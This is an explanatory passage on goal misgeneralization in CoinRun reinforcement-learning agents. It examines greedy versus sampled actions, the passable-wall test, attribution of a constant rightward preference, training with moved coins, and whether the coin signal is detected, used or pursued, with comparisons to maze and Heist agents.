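A collection rate also depends on how the program turns the policy's probabilities into actions. It can *sample*, drawing each action at random according to those probabilities, or always take the most probable action. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared these two methods and a policy that chose actions uniformly at random on eight Procgen games.

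In CoinRun, Keshari left the coin in its usual place at the end of each level. The agents trained on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps, 1/25 as many as the 2022 agents. The table shows their average reward on new levels, where reaching the coin earns a reward of 10.

| How the program chose actions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| All actions equally likely | 3.28 |
| Most probable action of the trained policy | 3.57 |
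| Sampled from the trained policy | 5.72 |

The same trained networks completed 57% of levels when their actions were sampled, but only 36% when they always took the most probable action, a result not distinguishable from random play. Suppose that, in front of an obstacle, a policy gives "right" a probability of 40% and "jump right" 35%. An agent that always takes the most probable action will push against the obstacle until time runs out. With sampling, the chance of not choosing "jump right" in ten steps is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%. Keshari considers this kind of repeated failure a plausible explanation but did not isolate the cause.

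The two methods give nearly the same results when a policy strongly favours one action, so the difference should be smaller for well-trained agents. It could still affect how many moved coins they take. A character that has reached the end wall may have hundreds of steps left, and with sampling, an occasional step to the left could bring it back to a nearby coin. Moved-coin rates are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same method and time limit.

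Random play is also a weak baseline in this game. The Procgen benchmark takes its minimum score from a policy trained with the image masked out, and on easy levels of CoinRun that minimum is 5 out of 10. A policy with no image and no memory can only draw its actions from one fixed distribution, which is evidently enough to complete about half of the easy levels. A reward of 5.72 is well above random play but only slightly above what an agent can earn without seeing anything.

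### Through the end wall

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to try to tell whether the agent was moving right or going to the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall. A policy that sought the highest value estimate would have stayed there or come back.

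The agent stopped in none of the 114 cases, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 2.6%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, a goal they call a proxy of a proxy.

The mismatch is easier to understand in light of how PPO trains the actor. If the value estimate dropped from 0.95 to 0.80 as the character passed through the wall, the basic quantity in the advantage calculation would be

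δ = 0 + 0.999 × 0.80 − 0.95 ≈ −0.15,

and training would make that step less likely. But the wall was solid throughout training, so no such step ever happened and the actor never received this correction.

The space beyond the wall is also a weak test of what the agent learned, because the agent never saw it in training. The agent never had a reason to stop at the wall either, because the coin was beside it and pushing right remained a good action until the character touched the coin and the episode ended. An agent that steered by the wall could therefore have learned to approach it without learning to stay there. The table compares three possible rules.

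| Rule | Left of the wall | At the wall | Beyond the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour rightward actions everywhere | Right | Right | Right |
| Approach the wall if it is ahead, otherwise go right | Right | Right | Right |
| Go to the wall and stay there | Right | Stop | Turn back |

The result rules out the last rule but cannot distinguish between the other two.

The current version of the paper says that the experiments "confirm" the goal is moving right rather than moving to the wall, but it uses the more cautious "indicates" for the passable-wall result itself. It also allows that other goals, such as "navigating towards a tall, left-facing wall", might explain the behaviour, and says that showing one plausible proxy is enough for its purposes.

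The agent's play on ordinary levels is better evidence that it prefers moving right. For most of the run, neither the coin nor the end wall is in view, yet the agent runs right. Something other than those two objects must make it do so, whether a general preference for rightward actions or a response to the scenery.

Even a perfect coin-seeker would need to run right until a coin appears, but it would stop running right if it saw a coin behind it or on a ledge above.

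It is still unknown whether the end wall affects the policy's actions once it is in view. A researcher could test this by showing the network the same scenes with and without the wall and comparing the probabilities of the rightward actions. If these hardly changed, there would be little reason to think that the policy uses the wall.

### A preference that belongs to no object

Attribution could easily miss a general preference for moving right. Suppose a researcher applies integrated gradients, which divides an output among the features behind it, to the actor instead of the critic. The actor gives each action a score, called a *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If D is the logit for "right" minus the logit for "left", then

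P(right)/P(left) = e^D.

For layer activations a, the contributions of the features obey the sum rule

Σ Cᵢ = D(a) − D(0).

D(0) is what D equals when every activation in the layer is zero, just as F(0) is the value estimate in that case. D(0) can be nonzero because later layers add fixed numbers. It includes any preference that is the same in every image, so the method does not attribute that preference to any object.

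In a made-up example, let c be the strength of the coin signal and

D = 3 + 0.2c.

With no coin in view, the agent is about 20 (e³) times as likely to go right as left. A coin signal of strength 1 raises this ratio to about 25. Integrated gradients assigns a contribution of 0.2 to the coin and none to anything else. A display of the contributions would therefore highlight the coin as the reason for going right, even though the agent would almost always have gone right without it.

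Choosing another starting point, such as the average activations over many frames, would not help, because a constant is the same at both ends of the path and cancels out. Alongside the contributions, the researcher would have to report either D(0) or the average D over ordinary frames with no coin or end wall in view. The average is better because the network never receives an image that makes every activation zero.

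D(0) need not contain all of a steady preference for going right. The character is always at the centre of the image, and in the original game the velocity squares are always in the corner. If part of the preference depends on features that detect these, attribution will credit that part to those features. The 2020 agent's coin channel also responds to one of the squares, so a tendency to keep going right once moving could look like an effect of the coin unless the researcher separates the contributions by position.

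Taking the difference between two logits also cancels out any feature that adds the same amount to every logit. Such a feature can contribute positively to "right" but has no effect on the agent's choice, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, which studies a different kind of agent that chooses between going forward, left and right, also notes this property of softmax. It describes its own division of the logits as a single-step version of the 2020 method.

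The introduction to *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) says that the article's interface shows how objects influence both the value function and the policy, but the main example uses the value estimate. The article's clearest evidence about the policy comes from editing the hazard features. Those edits concern the agent's ability to avoid danger and don't explain its preference for going right.

In an online discussion, one researcher proposed looking for this preference more directly by finding the *circuit* behind it, the part of the network that makes the agent run to the right. The researcher suggested training a CoinRun agent that runs past coins, tracing the circuit, and then examining saved copies of the network from different stages of training to see how the circuit develops. A companion proposal was to retrain the agent to go after coins and track the change. No one is known to have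 published such a study.

Path patching, one of the suggested techniques, replaces the signals along one route through the network with those from another image. This works well when the two images lead to different actions. If a constant preference makes the agent go right in both images, swapping signals may change nothing, because the preference comes from fixed numbers in the network that are the same in both runs. Path patching would be better suited to finding what overrides the preference, such as the signal that makes the agent wait for an enemy. To test the preference itself, a researcher could reduce the fixed numbers that favour rightward actions and see whether the agent stops advancing but still avoids saws.

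The closest published work is on other games. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* studies a Heist agent that has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach the gem. The right direction depends on which object comes next, so the agent could not succeed by always favoring one side of the screen.

### Why running right was easier to learn

The benchmark score for masked images suggests that an agent could easily have learned to run right. A fixed mixture of actions completes about half of the easy levels, so a network can earn substantial reward before it recognises anything. The 2022 agents trained on harder levels, where a fixed mixture might do less well, but they could still have improved on random play early in training by favouring rightward actions.

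A simplified model of the actor shows why this might slow down learning about the coin. Let the logit for "right" be

z = b + wc,

where b is a constant preference, c is 1 if the coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight the policy gives the coin. When the agent goes right and the action has advantage A, the basic policy-gradient updates are proportional to

A(1 − P) for b, and A(1 − P)c for w,

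where P is the current probability of going right. The constant b gets an update at every such step, but w gets one only when the coin is in view. If the coin appears in a tenth of the frames, b receives ten times as many updates.

The factor 1 − P then slows the learning of both. If P rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so each new step with the coin in view changes w only a tenth as much as before. A real network has many more weights, and PPO also limits each update, but the same effect could occur there, because an agent that already reaches the coin by running right has little to gain from learning about the coin.

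Anything the policy does learn about the coin may also be of little use after training. In training the coin was always to the right, so going left never helped the agent reach it. A positive w in this model makes the agent more likely to go right when it sees a coin, even if the coin is behind the character.

Brown and Young found a related effect in mazes where agents had to reach an object of a particular shape and colour. They trained 108 agents on one goal or on two goals in succession, then placed them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value that feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than they would have otherwise. If the same thing happens within a single training run, an early preference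 for going right could make it harder for an agent to learn a preference for coins.

This is only indirect support, because their goals were always visible objects and no fixed direction led to them. It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will favour. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Because the favoured feature differed between these experiments, general statements about "salient" features do not explain why the CoinRun agents learned to go right.

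### How few moved coins change the rule

If the agents learned to run right because nothing in training discouraged it, moving the coin in a few training levels should make them less likely to ignore it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents run past it far less often, and that moving it in more levels helped further. One reader of the team's first chart, from 2021, estimated that the 2% change had cut the rate to about a third.

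Moving the coin in 2% of 100,000 training levels affects 2,000 levels. If episodes average about 100 steps, an agent plays about 2 million episodes in training, including about 40,000 with a moved coin, which is plenty of practice. The possible gain in average reward is still small. An agent that already takes 59% of moved coins by accident could gain at most 41% of the reward on 2% of the levels, or about 0.8% overall.

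Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position instead of the share of levels. Their agents trained on nearly 100 million levels with varied layouts, about a thousand times as many levels as the 2022 agents, but still ran past moved coins if the coin had always been at the end during training. An agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in new levels.

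With that change, the coin could be at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length, because the program chose positions in steps of 10%. If all three were equally likely, the coin was away from the end in two-thirds of the levels. It also often had no end wall beside it, so it would have looked much like a coin in the middle of a level.

A similar change had less effect in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents learned to find cheese elsewhere more often, but they kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. So an agent can keep following a proxy even if it occasionally fails during training.

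Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examine this mathematically. They call a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy there can cost the agent reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose that training stops at some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if

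α ≤ ε,

at least one of the policies that training could accept pursues the proxy and does badly when distinguishing levels become common. Such a policy loses at most α in training, which is too little for training to rule it out. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which acceptable policy an agent learns depends on things the theorem leaves out, such as how easy each one is to learn.

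Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three kinds of maze, with between 0.001% and 10% of the levels distinguishing the intended goal from the proxy. Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization until the share reached about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. They also point out that the CoinRun experiments did not go below 2%, so nobody knows how small a share would have worked in that game.

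Another of their experiments supports the idea that rarity was the problem. They used training methods that replay the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. These methods usually trained the agent on distinguishing levels more often than ordinary training did. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, they prevented the failure when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed at that share.

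These results show what changes the agent's behaviour, but not how its network changes. An agent trained with some moved coins still has to run right when no coin is in view, so its preference for moving right may be as strong as that of an agent trained without them. It must also have learned to go up, down or back for a coin when it sees one. No known study has compared its network with that of an agent that runs past coins.

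## What it means to detect the coin and not pursue it

The 2020 agent has a feature that detects coins in training levels, yet the agent runs past coins that are not at the end. Information about the coin can be *present* in the network without later layers *using* it, and later layers can use it without the agent *pursuing* the coin, meaning acting to reach it. Saying that the agent sees the coin and doesn't care about it combines claims about all three.

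### The evidence each claim needs

A layer contains information about the coin if you can tell from its activations whether a coin is in view. Researchers often test this by training a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the activations. The input image already contains this information, so a successful probe on a later layer shows only that the earlier layers have not discarded it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, says that probing studies have found many kinds of information in model activations, but that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence. The survey covers several checks, including control tasks, in which a researcher trains the same probe on arbitrary labels to see how much of its success comes from the probe itself.

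To show that the network uses the coin information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether an output changes. Removing the coin signal when the image has a coin tests whether the signal is necessary for the output, and adding it when the image has no coin tests whether it is sufficient. The actor and critic produce separate outputs, so the critic could use a signal that the actor does not.

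If an agent is pursuing the coin, the coin's effect on its actions must depend on the coin's position and favour actions that bring the character closer. A coin might instead make the character jump more often wherever the coin is, as a box might, and that would not be pursuit. The table shows the log-odds for four made-up actors, calculated as the logit for "right" minus the logit for "left".

| Actor | No coin in view | Coin to the right | Coin to the left |
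|---|---|---|---|
| Does not use the coin | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses the coin as a cue to go right | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Has a weak pull towards coins | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Pursues coins | 3 | 6 | −3 |

All four actors go right in training, where the coin is always to the right. The second actor uses the coin signal, and removing that signal would change its action probabilities, but it doesn't pursue coins. Only placing the coin on the left would distinguish it from the third and fourth actors.

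For the 2020 agent's coin feature, the evidence for each claim is uneven.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Activations with and without a coin | Image patches from training levels |
| Used by the critic | Value estimates with the signal removed or added | Attribution, and one background shape that the network mistook for a coin |
| Used by the actor | Action probabilities with the signal removed or added | None |
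| Pursued | Movement towards coins on either side | The agent runs past moved coins unless it hits them by accident |

These gaps leave several explanations open. The coin feature may affect only the critic, signal that the end of the level is near, respond only to coins in their usual surroundings, or draw the agent toward the coin too weakly to overcome its preference for moving right. More than one of these could be true.

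### A signal for the critic alone

In the 2020 agent, the actor and critic share every layer except the last, which might seem to rule out a signal that reaches only one of them. It does not. The architecture listed in *Understanding RL Vision* has 512 units just before the output layer. Let Δh be the change in those 512 numbers when a coin appears, u the critic's weights, and wᵢ the actor's weights for action i. Then

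change in the value estimate = u · Δh,

change in the log-odds of action i against action j = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · Δh.

The coin does not change the policy if the second quantity is zero for every pair of actions. With nine actions, that is at most eight independent conditions on the 512 entries of Δh, which can still vary in at least 504 dimensions. Unless u is a linear combination of the differences wᵢ − wⱼ, some of that variation will change the value estimate.

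In training, detecting the coin was also more useful to the critic than to the actor. The critic could use the coin to make its value estimate more accurate, but the actor didn't need to change what it was already doing to reach a coin at the end of the level. Detecting a buzzsaw, by contrast, helps the actor because the agent has to act differently to avoid it, and disconnecting the saw feature did make the agent run into saws.

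In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured how much the information needed for the two outputs differs. They trained agents on the 16 Procgen games, with 200 levels per game and 25 million steps. In some agents, the actor and critic shared a *representation*, the set of numbers a network computes from an image before producing its output. In others, the actor and critic had separate representations.

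The team then estimated how much each representation revealed about several quantities. The measure, *mutual information*, is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))].

The mutual information between X and Y is zero if they are independent and grows as more can be inferred about one from the other. Each measurement used 4,096 time steps of play by the trained agent. The table shows how the separate representations of PPO agents differed from a shared one.

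| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the image comes from | −20% | +35% |
| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive images | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two images are successive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's representation specialised in information about actions, and the critic's specialised in how the game unfolds and which level was being played. The team illustrates the reason with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts or rejects parts. The actor needs to represent only whether the current part is defective, while the critic also needs to represent how many parts are left. Similarly, a CoinRun critic benefits from representing how much of the level remains, though this information often makes no difference to the next action.

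The second row fits less well with the idea of a signal for the critic alone. Information about future reward rose almost as much in the separate actor as in the separate critic, although nothing trained that actor to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor's representation kept about 90% of the information available in the images, whether or not the critic had its own representation. They conclude that the critic influenced which situations the agent got into, so the images themselves contained more information about reward. This is an example of information that is present in an actor's representation without having been put there for the actor's use.

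The study pooled its results across games and did not measure anything about coins. Its clearest differences also come from separate networks, whereas the 2020 and 2022 agents each use shared convolutional layers. The results make it plausible that different parts of an agent play different roles in handling the coin, but they do not show that this happens in either kind of agent.

This reading fits the 2020 agent's positive attribution and its brief false detection of a coin, though neither is much evidence about the actor. The reading has less support for the 2022 agents, because a visible coin had no significant effect on the critic either.

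Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable, reproducible claims. This reading would be easy to falsify. A researcher could disconnect the 2020 agent's coin feature everywhere except in the corner with the velocity squares, and compare both outputs on the same images. The reading would be wrong if the action probabilities changed about as much as they do for the hazard features.

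### A sign that the end is near

The critic might respond to the coin as a sign that the end of the level is near. Suppose that a level takes 100 steps and that the agent succeeds 99.5% of the time, as the 2020 agent does. With a discount of 0.999 per step, the correct value at the start is 0.995 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.900. With 10 steps left and no dangers ahead, it is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990. Most of that 0.09 rise comes from the shorter wait, and only about 0.005 from the dangers that the character has survived. Anything that shows how close the end is, whether a coin, a wall or a change in the scenery, therefore helps a critic estimate the value more accurately.

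This makes it risky to conclude from a positive contribution that "the critic values the coin." PPO trains the critic to predict reward, so anything that regularly comes shortly before reward will raise a good critic's prediction. Similarly, if a smoke detector went off before every meal, hearing it would raise a person's expectation of food, whether or not they valued the sound.

The 2022 critic's estimates support part of this reading. They stayed high at the end of the level even without a coin, so they followed closeness to the end more than the chance of touching a coin. But if the coin were a strong landmark for the end, a coin in the middle of the level should have raised the estimates, and it had no significant effect there. The simplest version of the landmark reading is therefore doubtful for the 2022 agents, though the critic might rely on the coin only when other signs of the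 end are present.

Ordinary training never separated "the coin brings reward" from "the coin means that the end is near", so the coin feature may not represent one rather than the other.

### A coin in its usual surroundings

If the feature responds to a coin beside a wall but hardly at all to a coin by itself, the summary "sees the coin and doesn't care" is wrong about the agent seeing the coin, because the signal for a moved coin would be weak or missing before the critic or the actor could use it.

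The false coin beside a wall and the 2021 team's impression that coin detection depended on context both suggest this, though neither is conclusive. Trinh and colleagues found further evidence in another CoinRun agent, whose late layers seemed not to represent the coin, but earlier layers may contain information that late ones lack.

A weak response to coins in one channel would not mean the agent can't detect them, because the network may have other ways of doing so, as it does for buzzsaws.

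This reading also affects whether the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues require that a little further tuning would make the agent do the intended task well, and an agent that can't detect moved coins might not meet that condition. One result suggests that the standard agent is not far from meeting it. Armstrong and colleagues retrained an agent for 100,000 extra steps, 0.05% of the 200 million in the main training, and it took clearly more moved coins than the standard agent. It was still well short of mastery, but it would be surprising if the network had learned to recognise coins from nothing in so little time.

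### A pull that moving right overrides

The agent might detect moved coins and have a slight tendency to go towards them, which its stronger tendency to go right usually hides. The third actor in the table of log-odds shows how hard this could be to notice. It goes left on 4.7% of its moves with no coin in view, and on 7.6% with a coin on the left. In a simplified game where every move is one step left or right, ten moves would take it an average of 9.1 steps to the right with no coin in view and 8.5 with a coin on the left, so to someone watching, it would appear to ignore coins.

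This is the only reading in which the agent pursues the coin at all. The main evidence for it is that the 2022 agents missed moved coins somewhat less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicts, but this could also happen if seeing the coin only made them jump. Placing the coin behind the character would help separate the two explanations. If the coin attracts the agent, the agent should be more likely to go left, whereas if the coin only triggers jumps, its effect should not depend on which side it is on.

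A coin behind the character is also the hardest case for the agent, because it never saw one there in training. An agent could have learned to move towards coins that are ahead or slightly above without learning anything about coins behind it. A fairer first test would put the coin on a ledge ahead, either above or below the route the agent would otherwise take, and measure whether the agent changes its route towards the coin.

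Researchers found that a related maze agent has a pull towards the intended goal, which competes with a learned tendency to go elsewhere. They traced part of that pull to particular channels in its network. CoinRun agents may have a similar pull towards the coin, but this is a conjecture.

### The maze agent's cheese channels

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained by the team behind the 2022 CoinRun agents, with the same algorithm, type of network, and number of levels and steps. The agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

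To see what the agent's choice of route depended on, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 attempts at mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted which attempts would succeed with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when it was near the corner and near the point where the routes split. Straight-line distance mattered even after the model allowed for walking distance, although only walking distance should matter to an agent trying to reach the cheese quickly. The team takes this as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's tendency to pursue it.

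A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The team picked out 11 channels by eye that were active wherever the cheese was, which shows that the layer contains information about the cheese's location. They then tested in several ways whether the policy used this information.

In *resampling*, the team replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze and let the rest of the network run as usual. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should be close to zero, so they must also carry something else.

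The team also used a control, measuring the average change in action probabilities over 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

A different cheese position produced a larger change only for the cheese channels. The gap is small, and the team calls the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if their account were entirely right.

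A more striking test changed a single activation out of 32,768. The team set one point in one cheese channel to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. To measure this, they computed a normalized path probability for each square,

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the actions that lead straight there. In 13 by 13 mazes, with the real cheese removed, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of steering towards cheese. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Even an agent with a demonstrated cheese signal does not follow it everywhere.

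Finally, the team computed a "cheese vector", the activations with the cheese present minus those with it absent. Subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, and in many mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector made no difference. Similarly, if an edit that strengthened the coin signal in a CoinRun agent left its actions unchanged, the actor might still depend on that signal at its normal strength.

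### What the maze result implies for CoinRun

All three claims are true of the maze agent in at least some mazes: its network contains the position of the cheese, its policy uses that position, and the agent goes to the cheese. This shows that a goal-misgeneralizing agent can have such a signal, which makes it more plausible that the CoinRun agent is weakly drawn to the coin, although the two agents would have learned the signal for different reasons.

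In the maze, the cheese could be on any free square in a 5 by 5 region, so an agent that always went to the same corner square would often have missed it. The actor had to locate the cheese to take the last few steps. In CoinRun, the coin was always next to the end wall, so running right was enough to reach it.

A maze agent trained with the cheese always in the same square would be a closer match to CoinRun. The 2022 team trained a series of networks with the cheese placed in regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. Mini and colleagues report that the networks with the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. They searched for cheese channels in the 5 by 5 network. Repeating the search on the 1 by 1 network would show whether an agent that doesn't pursue the cheese still tracks it, which is nearly the same question as the one about the coin.

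Simulating a coin in CoinRun would also take more work than simulating cheese in the maze. The maze agent sees the entire maze, and the cheese stays at the same point in the image until the agent reaches it, so one fixed edit can simulate cheese in one place. The CoinRun view moves with the character, so a researcher would have to move the edit at every step to simulate a coin at a fixed place in the level.

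### One set of channels for several objects

The later convolutional layers of the key-collecting Heist agent use the same channels for all three keys and the gem. The 2026 study compared the objects by placing each one in turn at the end of the same corridor and recording the network as the character followed the same route. A channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way for all four objects, with correlations averaging 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next, but its overall level differed between objects.

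To test whether that level affected the agent's choice, the researchers built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. With its activations unchanged, the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of attempts. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key in 94%. When they subtracted 5.8, it went for the red key in 52%. Such large shifts can push the network into states it would never reach in play, so they don't prove the agent ordinarily chooses its target this way.

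A gentler edit gave stronger evidence. In these layers, negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero once it had collected the object there. When the researchers set the activations in chosen regions to zero, which is within the normal range, the agent avoided those regions every time, whichever object was there. The same channels that distinguished the objects therefore steered the agent by place when edited, so knowing what a channel distinguished was not enough to predict its effect on the agent.

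The same could be true of the CoinRun coin channel. The 2020 team labelled it by the patches that activate it most, and those patches don't show how a weak or moderate activation affects the later layers. But the particular mechanism may not carry over to CoinRun. The 2020 team analysed activations after negative values had been set to zero, so layer 2b could not show negative markings of this kind. The Heist agent also had to choose among several objects, whereas CoinRun has only one object to collect.

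The interventions on the three agents also differ in how much they show about the intended goal.

| Agent | Signal | What researchers changed | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 CoinRun agent | Buzzsaws, left-moving enemies | Disconnected the feature | More deaths from that danger |
| 2020 CoinRun agent | Coin | Nothing reported | Unknown |
| Maze agent | Cheese | Replaced, added or subtracted the signal | Often went elsewhere |
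| Heist agent | Keys and gem | Shifted a whole layer, or set regions to zero | Chose another object |

### Goals as descriptions and goals as mechanisms

Whether the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal, or any goal, depends partly on what the word means. The 2021 team used it for a description of behaviour. They took an agent's *behavioural objective* to be whatever it appears to be optimising, and compared this to the *intentional stance*, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as if it had aims. Langosco and colleagues made the idea more exact. After observing a path τ, an observer can assign each possible reward function R the weight

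η(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) η(R),

using the prior weight η(R) and the path probability P(τ | R) from the agent-and-device test.

Suppose an agent runs past a visible coin to the end wall, and an observer starts with equal weights for three goals. Using made-up numbers, a coin-seeker would take that path with probability 0.001, and a wall-seeker or a right-mover with probability 0.2. The observer should then give the coin a weight of about 0.2% and each of the other goals about 49.9%. No finding about the coin feature changes these weights, because the calculation uses only the path as evidence. On this view, the agent's goal is to move right or to reach the end, and the coin detector is a detail of how the network works.

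This view is useful for prediction, but more than one description of an agent's goal may fit what it does. The same team trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. When placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. The team described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter suggested that the goal might be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Neither description would have led anyone to expect this, but a network that steers towards anything that looks like a key would do it.

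The description view is also awkward to apply to the critic. Langosco and colleagues say that the actor and the critic learned different proxy goals, but their formal definition concerns the paths a policy takes, and a critic doesn't take any. Saying that the critic's goal is the end wall describes how one of the network's outputs responds to images, which is already a claim about the inside of the agent.

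Mini and colleagues look for goals inside the network. They describe internal objectives and circuits that correspond to them, and they count the cheese channels as part of a goal representation because editing those channels changes where the agent goes. This use of "goal" is stricter than the behavioural one, but it still doesn't require the network to compare plans or search for the best route. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that their experiments don't demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network runs its own optimization process.

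By the stricter standard, nobody has shown that the coin is part of a goal representation in the CoinRun agent. The coin feature remains a candidate until someone shows that editing it changes where the agent goes. Nobody has found a mechanism for moving right either, and there may be little to find. If the agent's preference for moving right consists mostly of fixed numbers that favour rightward actions in every image, the network doesn't represent a destination. On the mechanistic view, the agent would then have a habit rather than a goal, although it still behaves like an agent that pursues the wrong goal.
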